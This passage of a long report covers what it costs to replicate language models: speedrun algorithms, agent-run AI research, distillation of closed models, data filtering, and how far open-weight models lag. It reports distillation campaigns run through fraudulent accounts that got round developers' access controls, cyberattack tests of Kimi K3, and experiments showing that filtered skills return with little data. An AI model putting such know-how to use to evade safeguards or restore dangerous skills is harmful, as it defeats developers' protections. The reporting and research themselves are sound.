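Many of those algorithms came from the speedrun. METR (2026), a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do, classified the first 77 records, which together made training 31 times faster. Techniques taken directly from papers or software libraries contributed a factor of 6.7, adaptations of existing work a factor of 3, and original inventions a factor of 1.6. The best-known invention is Muon, an optimiser that evens out the changes to a block of weights so that a few strong directions don't dominate. The developers of two large Chinese models, Kimi K2 and GLM-4.5, later adopted it.

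*Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) estimated a general rate of progress using more than 200 published results from 2012 to 2023. It found that the compute needed to reach a given performance had halved about every eight months, with a 95% interval of 5 to 14 months. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026), a critical essay, lists this estimate with two others, of about 3-fold and 4-fold a year, which imply similar halving times.

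The cost of replicating GPT-2 has fallen more slowly than it would have if the compute needed had halved every eight months. Over seven years, that rate would cut the compute about 1,400-fold, before any improvement in hardware. The cost actually fell 600-fold with hardware included, which leaves perhaps 50- to 100-fold for everything else. A halving time of 14 months, the slow end of the range, would give 64-fold.

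One reason for the slower rate may be GPT-2's size. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) removed modern components one at a time from small models and measured how much more compute the models needed to reach the same loss. Most components reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of two, and all of them together reduced it by less than a factor of ten. Even with improvements from other papers included, the total gain at small scale stayed below 100-fold. Ho's group had estimated a gain of about 22,000-fold from 2012 to 2023.

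Much of the missing progress seems to appear only in large runs. Gundlach and colleagues compared Transformers with LSTMs, the type of network that language researchers mostly used before. The Transformer needed 7.9 times less compute to reach a modest loss and 29 times less to reach a lower one. They extrapolate that switching to Transformers and later rebalancing model size against training text account for 88% of the gains they could reconstruct. GPT-2 was already a Transformer, so the larger of these two improvements was in place by 2019.

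The largest model tested had only 29 million parameters, so the figures for large runs are extrapolations over many orders of magnitude. If the figures are right, published algorithms have helped developers with large budgets more than those with small ones. A group that wants to rebuild a large model would benefit too, but only if it could afford a large run.

### Know-how then and now

In 2019 Connor Leahy had to write his own training program and guess the settings. Today he could download nanochat, which Willison describes in *nanochat* as about 8,000 lines of code covering every stage from training the tokenizer to a web page for chatting with the finished model. The user mainly chooses one number, the network's depth, and the program calculates the width, learning rates and other settings from it.

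METR (2026) estimated in July that speedrun contestants had put about 1,650 hours into such programs, worth $250,000 at $150 an hour. The later records took around $2,500 of labour for each 1% improvement. Two leading contestants told METR that most of their time went on ideas that failed. They had each spent only $3,000–4,000 on computing, and one of them said, "The bottleneck was ideas, not compute." One of them spent about 70 hours on his first record, mostly learning how everything worked, and ten minutes on his last.

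The total is rough because METR had a language model guess the hours from the code, then scaled the guesses up to match what contestants remembered about six records. But the labour was clearly worth far more than the training run it improved, which now costs about 50 cents. A newcomer can use the improvements for free. According to *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months*, contestants had published many of those from the second half of 2025 only in the competition's code, not in papers.

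Students can now contribute at this level as coursework. *modded nanoGPT WR* (djdumpling, 2026) describes how three students in a Yale class on AI infrastructure submitted a record of 81.2 seconds in May 2026, after dozens of failed experiments. Like the Brown students in 2019, they had free hardware and built on other people's programs, but they started from a much better program and could find out within two minutes whether an idea worked.

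People who don't follow a ready-made recipe still run into some of Leahy's problems. The blogger suzyahyah rebuilt the smallest GPT-2 with general-purpose tools and rented chips, and had to search for the right learning rate. The software's default was ten times too low, and a rate ten times too high made training unstable. The finished model matched OpenAI's on HellaSwag, a test of choosing the sensible ending for a passage. But it did worse at predicting Wikipedia text, with a perplexity of 52.1 compared with 42.5 for the original, and suzyahyah couldn't tell whether the data or the settings caused the difference.

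The match on HellaSwag is weak evidence that the two models perform equally well, because both chose the right ending about 29% of the time and guessing among the four options would score 25%. Replicators can now get a working model cheaply and reliably, but they need several tests to show that it performs as well as the original, and a poorly chosen test can miss a shortfall.

### Agents that do the work

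AI agents can now supply some of the skill themselves. An agent is a language model in a loop that lets it edit a program, run it, read the results and try again. Zhao, Magka and colleagues (2025), in *The Automated LLM Speedrunning Benchmark*, tested whether agents could reproduce known improvements. They made 19 tasks from successive speedrun records, gave the agent the program behind one record and asked it to match the next. The score was the fraction of the human speedup that the agent recovered:

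$$\text{FSR}=\frac{t_{\text{old}}-t_{\text{agent}}}{t_{\text{old}}-t_{\text{new}}}$$

Here $t_{\text{old}}$ and $t_{\text{new}}$ are the training times of the two human records and $t_{\text{agent}}$ is the agent's time. Without hints, no agent averaged more than 20%. The best agent, which used OpenAI's o3-mini, reached about 46% when given pseudocode, a text description and a short paper explaining the change.

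The agent did much worse when it had to build on its own earlier work. It recovered about 60% of the first speedup, 20% of the second and none of the third. This is a serious weakness for replication, because rebuilding a model means getting many steps right in a row. But the agents used models from early 2025, and later models can work on a project for days.

Karpathy set agents to work on nanochat in early 2026. His autoresearch program restricts the agent to one chip, one file of code and one score to improve. In March, agents made 110 changes to nanochat in about 12 hours, according to Blockchain News' *Karpathy's nanochat hits 2 hour GPT-2 training on 8x H100*. They lowered a small model's loss from 0.862 to 0.858 without slowing training. In June, Recursive's *First Steps Toward Automated AI Research* reported that the company's system reached the same loss 1.3 times faster than the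 best previous autoresearch result.

Prime Intellect, a company that builds tools for training AI models, ran larger tests on a version of the speedrun that counts training steps instead of seconds. Contestants may change only the optimiser and related settings. Its *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026) describes two weeks of work by agents based on Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5. The agents cut the record from 2,990 steps to 2,930, with about 100 interventions by staff. They used around 14,000 hours on H200 chips, which would cost about $42,000 at $3 an hour, nearly as much as the original GPT-2 run.

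Those agents relied heavily on ideas that human contestants were posting at the time. When Prime Intellect required every idea to be new, the agents failed to improve on their starting point. METR's July tests gave each agent up to $10,000. The two best models, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, made training only 1–1.5% faster, and the competition's maintainer would have accepted just over half of that gain.

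A month later, Prime Intellect's *Measuring Autonomous AI Research* reported quite different results. It tested 18 models without internet access, starting from a tuned baseline of 3,290 steps. The best human claim was 2,600 steps. Claude Fable 5 reached 2,726 in just under nine days, closing 81.7% of the gap. Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, closed 52.2%.

Claude Opus 4.8 gained only about 1.5% in METR's test but closed 39.4% of the gap in Prime Intellect's, partly because the starting points differed. METR's agents began with a program that 78 rounds of competition had already improved, while Prime Intellect's began with one that still lacked well-known improvements. The agents found nothing fundamentally new, but a replicator doesn't need them to, since copying a model mostly means making known methods work together. Prime Intellect's test is therefore closer to what a replicator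 does.

These experiments leave out much of what made GPT-3 hard to copy. Every agent worked on a model small enough to train on a single machine, and a score quickly showed whether a change had helped. None had to keep nearly a thousand chips running for two months, as Meta's engineers did for OPT-175B, or decide what to do when an expensive run started to go wrong. Agents have made the skill needed to train a small model widely available, but it is unclear from public tests how far they can replace experienced engineers on a very large run.

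### Old models get cheaper while new ones cost more

The cost of training GPT-2 has fallen 2.5-fold a year, but Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute used to train notable models has grown 4.1-fold a year. Hardware prices per operation fell roughly 1.4- to 1.6-fold a year between 2019 and 2024, on the two calculations above. If both trends continue, the cost of a leading training run will grow 2.5- to 3-fold a year, about as fast as the cost of training GPT-2 falls.

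A group with a fixed budget can therefore afford ever better models and still fall further behind the newest. Suppose that a model costs $K$ to train today, that the cost of matching it falls by a factor of $g$ each year, and that the group can spend $B$. It has to wait

$$t=\frac{\ln(K/B)}{\ln g}$$

years. The table applies this to the run of $5\times10^{26}$ FLOP, at $870 million. The slower rate is GPT-2's. The faster one combines a 3-fold yearly gain from algorithms with a 1.5-fold gain from hardware.

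| Budget for the run | Wait if costs fall 2.5-fold a year | Wait if costs fall 4.5-fold a year |
|---|---|---|
| $100 million | 2.4 years | 1.4 years |
| $1 million | 7.4 years | 4.5 years |
| $50,000 | 10.7 years | 6.5 years |

By the same formula, the wait for GPT-2 was zero, because in 2019 the Brown students had enough donated computing to match OpenAI's run. They needed time to collect data and get their programs working, but they didn't have to wait for prices to fall. A $40 copy in 2026 shows how cheaply a seven-year-old model can be reproduced, but it is very weak evidence of whether anyone could copy a current model in the months after its release, when a delay would matter most to its developer.

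The waits in the table are rough and apply only to a group that trains from scratch. They could be too short, because current developers publish much less about their methods than OpenAI did about GPT-2, and a group that had to rediscover those methods would also pay for failed experiments. They could also be far too long, because a group that starts from an existing open-weight model, or trains on the outputs of a stronger one, avoids most of the cost.

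## Experiments on regaining a capability without the original weights

In distillation, a group trains its own model, often an existing open-weight one, on the outputs of a stronger model. A developer that keeps its weights private but offers hosted access can therefore still give outsiders the outputs they need to copy some of the model's abilities.

### How distillation works

Developers call the stronger model the teacher and the model they are training the student. A typical project has four steps:

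1. Collect prompts that call for the skill, such as competition mathematics problems.
2. Send them to the teacher and save its answers. If the teacher writes out its working first, try to save that text too, which developers call a reasoning trace.
3. Discard bad answers, for example by running the code or checking the result against a known solution.
4. Fine-tune the student to predict the remaining answers token by token, just as GPT-2 learned to predict web text.

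In its original, more demanding sense, "distillation" required the student to match the probability that the teacher gave to every token in the vocabulary, which conveys much more than the one token the teacher produced. Nathan Lambert, who worked on the open model Olmo 3, points out in Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* that hosted services don't give users enough information to do this kind of distillation.

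Copying a model through its outputs requires access to the model, whereas copying it from a published recipe requires knowing how it was trained. In 2019 Connor Leahy had a description of how OpenAI trained GPT-2 but could not query the full model. A distiller can query the model at length and may know nothing about its training, but needs a student model capable of learning from the answers. The developer can hide reasoning traces and close distillers' accounts, but it can't take back answers they have already saved.

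### Imitations of ChatGPT in 2023

The first wave of cheap distillation followed ChatGPT's release. In early 2023 Stanford researchers fine-tuned Meta's LLaMA on answers from an OpenAI model to make Alpaca. Vicuna, a similar model, reached 90% of ChatGPT's quality according to its developers, and many people in the industry concluded that closed models would soon have no advantage.

Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) tested that conclusion in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*. They collected nearly 90,000 ChatGPT answers that people had posted online and fine-tuned models of 1.5 to 13 billion parameters on them. About 70 crowd workers then compared the imitation models' answers with ChatGPT's, without knowing which was which, and rated roughly 70% of the imitation models' answers as equal or better.

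On automatic tests of general knowledge, factual questions and programming, however, the imitations did no better than the models they started from, and sometimes did worse. They had picked up ChatGPT's confident tone and tidy structure. One imitation's explanation of two machine-learning methods had the same layout as ChatGPT's but was wrong throughout. Readers without expert knowledge can easily miss such errors, so fluent answers are poor evidence that a copy has the original's abilities.

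Imitating a narrow skill worked much better. The researchers had ChatGPT generate 6,000 questions and answers about facts found in Wikipedia, and a model trained only on those came close to ChatGPT's accuracy on that kind of question. They also found that using a larger starting model helped far more than adding imitation data. Imitation therefore looks more promising for somebody who needs a model for a single task than for a company that wants to rival ChatGPT.

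### Reasoning models after o1

In September 2024 OpenAI released o1-preview, a model that writes a long reasoning trace before it answers. OpenAI said it had trained the model with large-scale reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by trial and error, but it withheld the weights, the details of the method and the full traces. The Chinese company DeepSeek published the weights of a comparable model, R1, in January 2025.

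Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1*, describe an experimental version, R1-Zero, that they trained without any worked solutions. For each question the model wrote 16 answers, and a program rewarded those with the correct final result. The program then compared each answer's reward $r_i$ with those of the whole group:

$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_{16})}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_{16})}$$

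Training makes answers with a positive $A_i$ more likely and the others less likely. Suppose a correct answer earns 1, a wrong one earns 0, and 4 of the 16 are correct. Each correct answer then gets $A_i = 1.73$ and each wrong one $-0.58$. If all 16 are wrong, the rewards don't differ and the model learns nothing from the question, so the method needs a starting model that sometimes answers correctly.

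DeepSeek's V3-Base, a model with 671 billion parameters trained on 14.8 trillion tokens of text, solved 15.6% of the problems on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition for strong American school students. After 10,400 steps of reinforcement learning, the resulting model, R1-Zero, solved 77.9%, slightly more than the 74.4% reported for the full version of OpenAI's o1.

It is less clear that DeepSeek managed this without OpenAI's outputs. Guo and colleagues write that they trained V3-Base only on ordinary web pages and e-books and did not deliberately include text from OpenAI's models, but that some of the pages contained many answers those models had generated. They also think V3-Base could produce plausible solutions because its training text included a lot of worked reasoning. R1-Zero is good evidence that a developer with a strong base model can match o1 at mathematics without o1's weights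 or reasoning traces. It does not show how well the same method would have worked with a base model trained only on text from before chatbots.

To make the finished R1, the team first fine-tuned V3-Base on a few thousand examples of readable, conversational reasoning. The resulting model was better at following instructions but scored 59.0% on AIME, well below R1-Zero. Further reinforcement learning and fine-tuning raised the score to 79.8%. The initial examples helped with presentation, but most of the mathematical ability seems to have come from the model's own trial and error.

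### What the small budgets leave out

Several groups then reported reasoning models that cost very little to build. Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) built the best documented of these, s1, with 1,000 reasoning traces from Google's hosted Gemini model. They started with 59,029 questions from 16 sources and had Gemini answer them all. After removing badly formatted examples, they dropped every question that either of two Qwen models, Alibaba's open-weight family, could already solve. They chose a varied set from the rest, favouring questions with long traces.

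Fine-tuning Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on the 1,000 examples took 26 minutes on 16 H100s. The choice of examples mattered a lot, since 1,000 picked at random gave a much weaker model and all 59,000 gave little further improvement. Whether the answers were correct mattered less. An automatic grader judged only 53.6% of those in the chosen set to be right. During testing, whenever the model was about to stop reasoning, the program added the word "Wait" to make it continue, which raised its AIME score from 50.0% to 56.7%.

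| Model | Starting model | Source of reasoning examples | Examples | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | – | None | – | 26.7% |
| Sky-T1 | Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | QwQ-32B-Preview, open-weight | 17,000 | 43.3% |
| s1 | Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | Gemini, hosted | 1,000 | 56.7% |
| Bespoke-32B | Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | R1, open-weight | 17,000 | 63.3% |
| R1-Distill-32B | Qwen2.5-32B | R1, open-weight | 800,000 | 72.6% |
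| o1-preview | OpenAI's own | Not published | – | 44.6% |

On AIME, s1 beat o1-preview and came within one problem of its teacher, but the test has only 30 problems, so each is worth more than three percentage points. On GPQA Diamond, which has 198 doctoral-level science questions, s1 scored 59.6% and o1-preview 73.3%. The training examples were mostly mathematics, so these results fit the 2023 finding that a student model copies a narrow skill much more easily than a broad one.

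At $2.50 an hour, s1's fine-tuning run would cost about $17. Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, reported training Sky-T1 for less than $450. Neither figure includes the cost of training the Qwen base model. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) reports that Alibaba trained the 72-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 on 18 trillion tokens. If the 32-billion version was trained on as much text, its training took about $3.5\times10^{24}$ operations. That would cost around $6 million on rented H100s, about 350,000 times the cost of fine-tuning it into s1.

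The Berkeley project TinyZero repeated R1-Zero's reinforcement learning for an even lower headline cost of under $30, but on a number puzzle and with a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model. Hugging Face's Open-R1 was closer to a replication in the older sense, because it set out to rebuild the training data and code that DeepSeek had not released. However, it still used R1 to generate much of that data.

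All of these projects needed an open-weight model to start from, and most also needed one as a teacher. Google later hid Gemini's reasoning traces from users, probably for fear of distillation, according to Interconnects. That would not have stopped the s1 team for long, since the next version of s1 used traces from R1 instead, according to the review *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026). But if no developer had published a base model as good as Qwen2.5, a $17 budget would not have been enough to produce a comparable model.

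A student model's size also limits how much it can learn. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) points out that training on the same R1 examples brought a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model to 72.6% on AIME, but a 1.5-billion-parameter one to only 28.9%.

### The dispute over Chinese models

American officials and developers argue that Chinese companies owe much of their recent progress to distilling American models. If they are right, offering hosted access to those models has removed a good part of the delay that withholding their weights would otherwise cause.

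Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) gives the most detailed public figures on distillation. It reports that three Chinese developers made more than 16 million exchanges with Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. MiniMax was responsible for over 13 million, Moonshot for 3.4 million and DeepSeek for 150,000. Anthropic doesn't sell access in China, so the developers used resellers, one of which ran more than 20,000 accounts at once. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

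OpenAI made a similar complaint that month, telling a committee of the US House of Representatives that DeepSeek employees had found ways around its access restrictions, according to Just Security. In June Anthropic accused Alibaba too, according to *Alibaba, DeepSeek have 'systematically' siphoned AI models, says US* (Shepard, 2026).

In *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (8 September 2026), the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI named six companies and called distillation the core of their development strategy, "not merely a supplement". They also called DeepSeek's published training cost of $5.6 million misleading, because it leaves out the cost of data obtained from American models.

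The agencies list the models they say DeepSeek used between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. But the list includes GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out in August and September 2025, long after R1. The agencies may have meant later versions of DeepSeek's models. They also infer the importance of distillation from the scale and sophistication of the campaigns, without estimating how much it improved any model.

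Lambert estimated the total at 150 to 400 billion tokens, assuming 10,000 to 25,000 per exchange, with nearly all of them for MiniMax and Moonshot. That is much more than the 20 billion tokens of example answers used for Olmo 3, and he thinks it could noticeably improve a model's post-training. He considers DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges negligible.

That last judgement may be too hasty. At Lambert's rate, 150,000 exchanges would be 1.5 to 3.75 billion tokens, and Epoch AI estimates that distilling R1 into a smaller model takes about 4 billion. DeepSeek's exchanges may have been much shorter than the programming sessions behind Lambert's estimate, and a leading developer's model has less to gain from a teacher than a small Qwen model does. But s1 needed only 1,000 examples, so a low count doesn't show that the data was useless. Anthropic could also only count the exchanges it detected, so the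 true number may have been higher.

Beren (2026) raises a stronger objection in *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be*, arguing that distilled answers mostly give a model a starting point, and that the large gains come from reinforcement learning on its own attempts. A developer can't take those attempts from another model. Beren, whose company Zyphra also distils, thinks Chinese developers could do without American outputs by paying human experts, as American companies do, or by selecting their own models' best answers, though this would be slower and more expensive. R1-Zero supports this argument, at least for subjects in which a program can check the answer.

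Lambert reached a similar view in August in *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives*. He adds that the strongest model is often not the best teacher, and that developers of open models have had trouble using the newest ones. He also thinks Claude Fable 5 came out too late to have affected Moonshot's Kimi K3. A few weeks later, however, the security agencies wrote that Moonshot had extracted significant Fable 5 data to train K3. They may have seen account records that Lambert hasn't, but they published none.

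Epoch AI tried to estimate how much pretraining compute distillation saves. Distilling R1 into Qwen gave a several-fold saving on GPQA Diamond and a saving of orders of magnitude on a mathematics test, so the benefit depends heavily on the skill. Across a broad range of skills, Epoch AI tentatively guesses that the saving is several-fold, probably less than the tenfold gap in compute between the leading American companies and some of their Chinese rivals.

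Even that would matter to a developer trying to delay its rivals. If the cost of matching a model falls 2.5- to 4.5-fold a year, cutting that cost to a third lets a group with a fixed budget match the model roughly 9 to 14 months sooner. Rivals might therefore gain a broad capability much sooner than training costs alone suggest, even though distillation supplies only part of it.

Chinese officials reject the accusation. Reuters' *China Taps US AI Models To Train Homegrown Rivals* reported that at talks in Chengdu in July, they defended distillation as a standard technique and said they were open to acting against actual theft of intellectual property, but made no firm commitments. CNN's *US claims Chinese AI firms are carrying out ‘industrial-scale’ theft* reported that after the September advisory, the Chinese embassy in Washington called the focus on distillation a deliberate attack on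 China's AI industry. A commentary from Fudan University in Shanghai treats the American campaign as a new round of technology controls.

The technique is indeed ordinary. American developers routinely distil their own models, and the s1 team distilled Google's. But that doesn't address the complaint about fraudulent accounts or show how much the Chinese companies gained. A US official told Reuters that Washington considers distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with the developers' work called it one factor alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design. Settling this would require training the same model with and without the American outputs, which only the companies themselves could do.

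Tests of Moonshot's Kimi K3 offer some indirect evidence. British and American government testers compared it with leading US models at turning flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine into working attacks. Kimi K3 averaged 32.2%, against 76.2% for the US models. It never gained full control of the target in 41 tasks, while the US models did so in 20. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests this is because Anthropic's filters block advanced hacking requests, so Moonshot could not have collected many such answers from Claude. The testers had switched those filters off for the US models.

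If that explanation is right, a developer can slow the copying of a particular skill by blocking its models from demonstrating it, while still selling access to their other skills. But Moonshot may have had less compute or done less reinforcement learning on hacking tasks, and one model's low score isn't enough to distinguish these causes. K3 also completed a simulated attack on a small company network in one of ten attempts, so the filters had not entirely kept it from acquiring dangerous hacking skills.

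Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, has argued that the abilities of distilled models may not hold up as American companies get better at detecting distillation, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). That could be true of future models, but better detection would not weaken an open-weight model that people have already downloaded.

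### Withholding the data for a single skill

Developers sometimes also withhold a capability by removing the relevant text before training. Marosi and Antal (2026), in *General progress substitutes for specific training data in language models*, measured how long this delays a skill and how much data is needed to restore it. Their experiments concern data rather than weights, but they help explain why a missing skill is so easy to add to a good general model.

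Their main experiments used models trained on records of chess games. When a player's king is under attack (in check), the only legal moves are those that end the attack. The king is in check in about 7% of positions. The researchers left these positions in the games but removed some or all of the training signal for the replies, so the model read the moves without being corrected on its predictions of them. They then measured how much probability the model gave to legal escapes.

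The experiments measured the delay by a model's loss on everything except the tested capability, rather than in days. This general loss is the logarithm of perplexity, and it falls as a model improves overall. A small model that kept 10% of the signal reached a fixed level of skill only when its general loss was 0.40 lower than usual, which means its perplexity on other positions had to be about a third lower. The delay hardly changed across models from 9.7 million to 3 billion parameters. Converting it to months would require knowing how fast a developer's models are improving.

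Games with no checks in them still teach a model a lot about how to answer one. Marosi and Antal represent this contribution by a number $\tau$, measured relative to what the skill's own examples add. If a model keeps a fraction $f$ of those examples, its odds of a legal escape, as a share of a fully trained model's odds at the same general loss, are

$$\frac{\text{odds}(f)}{\text{odds}(1)}=\frac{f+\tau}{1+\tau}$$

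Early in training, $\tau$ was about 0.15, so a model with none of the examples had about 13% of the full odds. Later, $\tau$ fell to about 0.015, and such a model had 1.5% of the full odds. By this measure, withholding the data worked better as the models improved.

But the missing skill also became easier to restore. When the researchers put the training signal back, the models learned to escape check with less than 1% of the data they would have needed from scratch. Counting some preparatory steps, which contained none of the withheld examples, raises the figure to between 3.1% and 7.5%. The data needed fell about tenfold in chess and web text, and about fourfold in molecular strings, for each unit of log odds by which a normally trained model with the same general loss exceeded the target skill level.

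The two trends are compatible because a model can fail at a task while lacking only a small part of what the task requires. Among the legal replies, models trained on games without any checks ranked highest the move that was actually played 65–68% of the time, close to the 68–71% of fully trained models. They could already evaluate positions fairly well and mainly needed to learn which moves the rules forbid.

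| Withheld skill | What happened when the data returned |
|---|---|
| Passing in the board game Othello when no move is available | Learned within about eight training steps |
| Closing a ring in the text notation for molecules | Probability of the right symbol rose from 0.0004 to 0.36 in two steps |
| Naming capital cities, 7-billion-parameter model | 1.1% and 1.8% of the data needed from scratch, in two runs from the final checkpoint |
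| The programming language Rust, 7-billion-parameter model | 2.1% of the data needed from scratch closed half the gap in predicting Rust terms |

Marosi and Antal invented a false chess rule that scrambled the correct replies, to check whether the models were simply quick to learn anything new. A model trained from scratch learned the false rule as easily as the real one, but a model that already played chess needed 2.4 to 16 times as much data to learn the false rule as to learn the real one. The saving in data therefore came largely from knowledge related to the missing skill.

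The Rust experiment is closest to what a developer might do in practice, since it removed whole documents and left only 3% of the Rust text. The filtered model wrote code that compiled in 18% of attempts, compared with 45% for the unfiltered model. After more training on the full text, amounting to 13% of its training tokens, the filtered model reached 37%, compared with 41% for the unfiltered model. A model that can write some Rust is still far from a useful programmer, so this experiment doesn't show how hard it would be to restore a skill that takes many steps.

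Chess models that had never been trained on a skill needed 5 to 20 times as much data to acquire it as models that had learned it and then had it trained out. A developer who wants to publish weights without a dangerous skill should therefore filter the training data beforehand rather than try to erase the skill afterward.

Withholding data isn't a substitute for withholding weights, however. Marosi and Antal had the filtered model's weights throughout and could resume training at any time, as could anyone who downloaded such a model. Someone without access to a closed model's weights has to start from another model, and every better open-weight model is an option. If the pattern in these experiments also holds in that case, they will need less and less specialised data to add the missing skill as these models improve.

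Anyone trying to regain a capability by fine-tuning still has to get the training data. Chess games and Rust code are plentiful, while detailed instructions for making a weapon may be secret or may never have been written down. In an earlier experiment that Marosi and Antal cite, filtered models of 6.9 billion parameters resisted fine-tuning on 300 million tokens of the kind of material that had been filtered out. That is equal to only 0.055% of the amount of text used in pretraining, but it is about as many words as 2,000 long books.

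## Measurements of how far open-weight models lag

People who can't train a strong model have to wait for somebody else to publish the weights of a good enough substitute. Researchers measure this wait as lag, the time between a closed model reaching a score and an open-weight model reaching the same score. Most estimates from 2026 are between three and eight months. They differ mainly because researchers used different tests and different rules for deciding when an open model had caught up.

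### Calculating the lag

Imagine a chart with dates along the bottom and test scores up the side. One line steps up whenever a closed model sets a new record, and a lower line does the same for open-weight models. The vertical distance between the lines is a gap in score, and the horizontal distance is the lag. If $C(s)$ is the best closed score by date $s$ and $O(t)$ is the best open-weight score by date $t$, the lag on date $t$ is

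$$L(t)=t-\min\{s : C(s)\ge O(t)\}$$

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) calculates the lag for Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights Moonshot published on 4 November 2026. The model scored 337 on an index that the testing company Artificial Analysis maintains for comparing models over time. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that level 64 days earlier, on 1 September. On 3 December, 29 days after its release, Kimi K3.1 Pro was still the best open-weight model, so the lag had grown to 93 days.

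The lag grows by a day every day until a better open model is released, so each model's lag is lowest on its release day. If each new open leader starts $L_0$ days behind and leads for $T$ days, the average lag is $L_0+T/2$. Moonshot's previous model, Kimi K3, was 95 days behind when its weights came out in late July. If no other open model overtook it in the roughly 100 days before K3.1 Pro, the lag rose to about 195 days, averaging about 145, and then fell to 64 when K3.1 Pro was released.

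The lag also depends on a few companies' decisions to publish. The best American open-weight model on 3 December was Amazon's Ergo, which was 177 days behind. If only American companies had published weights, the lag on this index would have been about six months instead of three.

All these figures give the age of closed models that open models have already matched. A developer deciding whether to withhold a new model needs to know how long an open model will take to match it. On 3 December the best closed model, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368 and no open model had come close, so nobody could yet say how long matching it would take. The past lag is a good forecast only if the scores of the best open and closed models both keep rising steadily. Open models may take longer to catch up after a closed model makes an unusually large jump.

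### Five estimates for one model

DeepSeek published the weights of V4 Pro on 24 April 2026. Its own technical paper put the model about three to six months behind the leaders, according to the Council on Foreign Relations. Two government bodies also tested it: the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, CAISI, and the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), which published its results in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*

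| Basis of the estimate | Closed models at a similar level | Lag of DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek's published scores, as CAISI read them | Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 | About 2 months |
| DeepSeek's technical paper | – | 3 to 6 months |
| AISI's short hacking tasks | Claude Opus 4.5 | 5 months |
| AISI's simulated company network | Below Claude Sonnet 4.5 | More than 7 months |
| CAISI's tests in five subjects | GPT-5 | About 8 months |

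The model and its release date are the same in every row, so the fourfold spread comes entirely from the measurement.

CAISI combined its tests with a method that examiners use to compare students who have answered different questions. Each model $i$ has an ability $\theta_i$ and each task $j$ a difficulty $\delta_j$, and the chance that the model solves the task is

$$p_{ij}=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(\theta_i-\delta_j)}}$$

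A computer finds the abilities and difficulties that best fit all the results. CAISI then rescales the abilities so that each additional 400 points multiplies the odds of success by ten. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, released a day earlier, scored 1,260. The 460-point difference gives GPT-5.5 about 14 times DeepSeek's odds of solving a given task. On a task that DeepSeek V4 Pro solves half the time, GPT-5.5 should succeed about 93% of the time.

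The individual results show why DeepSeek could honestly report a much smaller gap:

| Test | Questions | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SMT 2025, school mathematics | Public | 96% | 94% | 99% |
| GPQA Diamond, science | Public | 90% | 91% | 96% |
| SWE-Bench Verified, fixing software | Public | 74% | 79% | 81% |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond, hacking puzzles | Public | 32% | 46% | 71% |
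| ARC-AGI-2, abstract reasoning | Mostly private | 46% | 63% | 79% |
| PortBench, rewriting programs in another language | Private | 44% | 60% | 78% |

All three models score near the maximum on the mathematics and science tests, so a better model could score only slightly higher. The large gaps are on the harder tests. CAISI chose its tests before seeing the results, which makes it less likely that it picked tests because DeepSeek did badly on them.

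The measured lag also depends on whether a test's questions are public. Public questions can end up in a model's training text, and developers can tune a model to a well-known test without improving it much at anything else. An independent analysis of 17 benchmarks in 2026 compared the lag on public and private tests. It measured the time between a closed model first passing a threshold and an open model passing the same one, with thresholds usually set every five percentage points. Open models were roughly four to six months behind on public tests and eight to ten on private ones.

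Part of that difference may be an artefact of how the private tests are run. Their owners often run open models through outside hosting companies to keep the questions secret, and these companies sometimes serve a slightly faulty version. Some supposedly private questions had also passed through closed developers' servers, which could have helped the closed models. CAISI avoided the hosting problem by running DeepSeek's model on rented machines and checking that it could reproduce the developer's score on GPQA Diamond. It still found a large shortfall on PortBench, so faulty hosting can't explain the whole gap.

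CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found that the open-weight model, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June, performed about as well overall as GPT-5.2 from the previous December, a lag of six months. Z.ai had claimed that GLM-5.2 ranked between Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 at programming, but it scored 42% on PortBench, compared with 61% for Opus 4.8.

### How an average can be three months or six

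Epoch AI has the longest series of lag estimates. It combines many benchmarks into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index, so it can compare models that were not all tested on the same benchmarks. In October 2025, it reported that open-weight models had been three months behind on average since January 2023. For January to May 2026, it found an average lag of four months.

These averages cover every day in the period, including days when the leading open model is getting old. But Epoch AI also uses a generous rule for deciding that an open model has caught up. It recalculates the index many times from random resamples of the test results, and counts an open model as having plausibly caught up if it beats an earlier closed leader in at least 5% of these recalculations. When Epoch AI required the open model's estimated score to be strictly higher, the 2026 average rose from four months to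 six.

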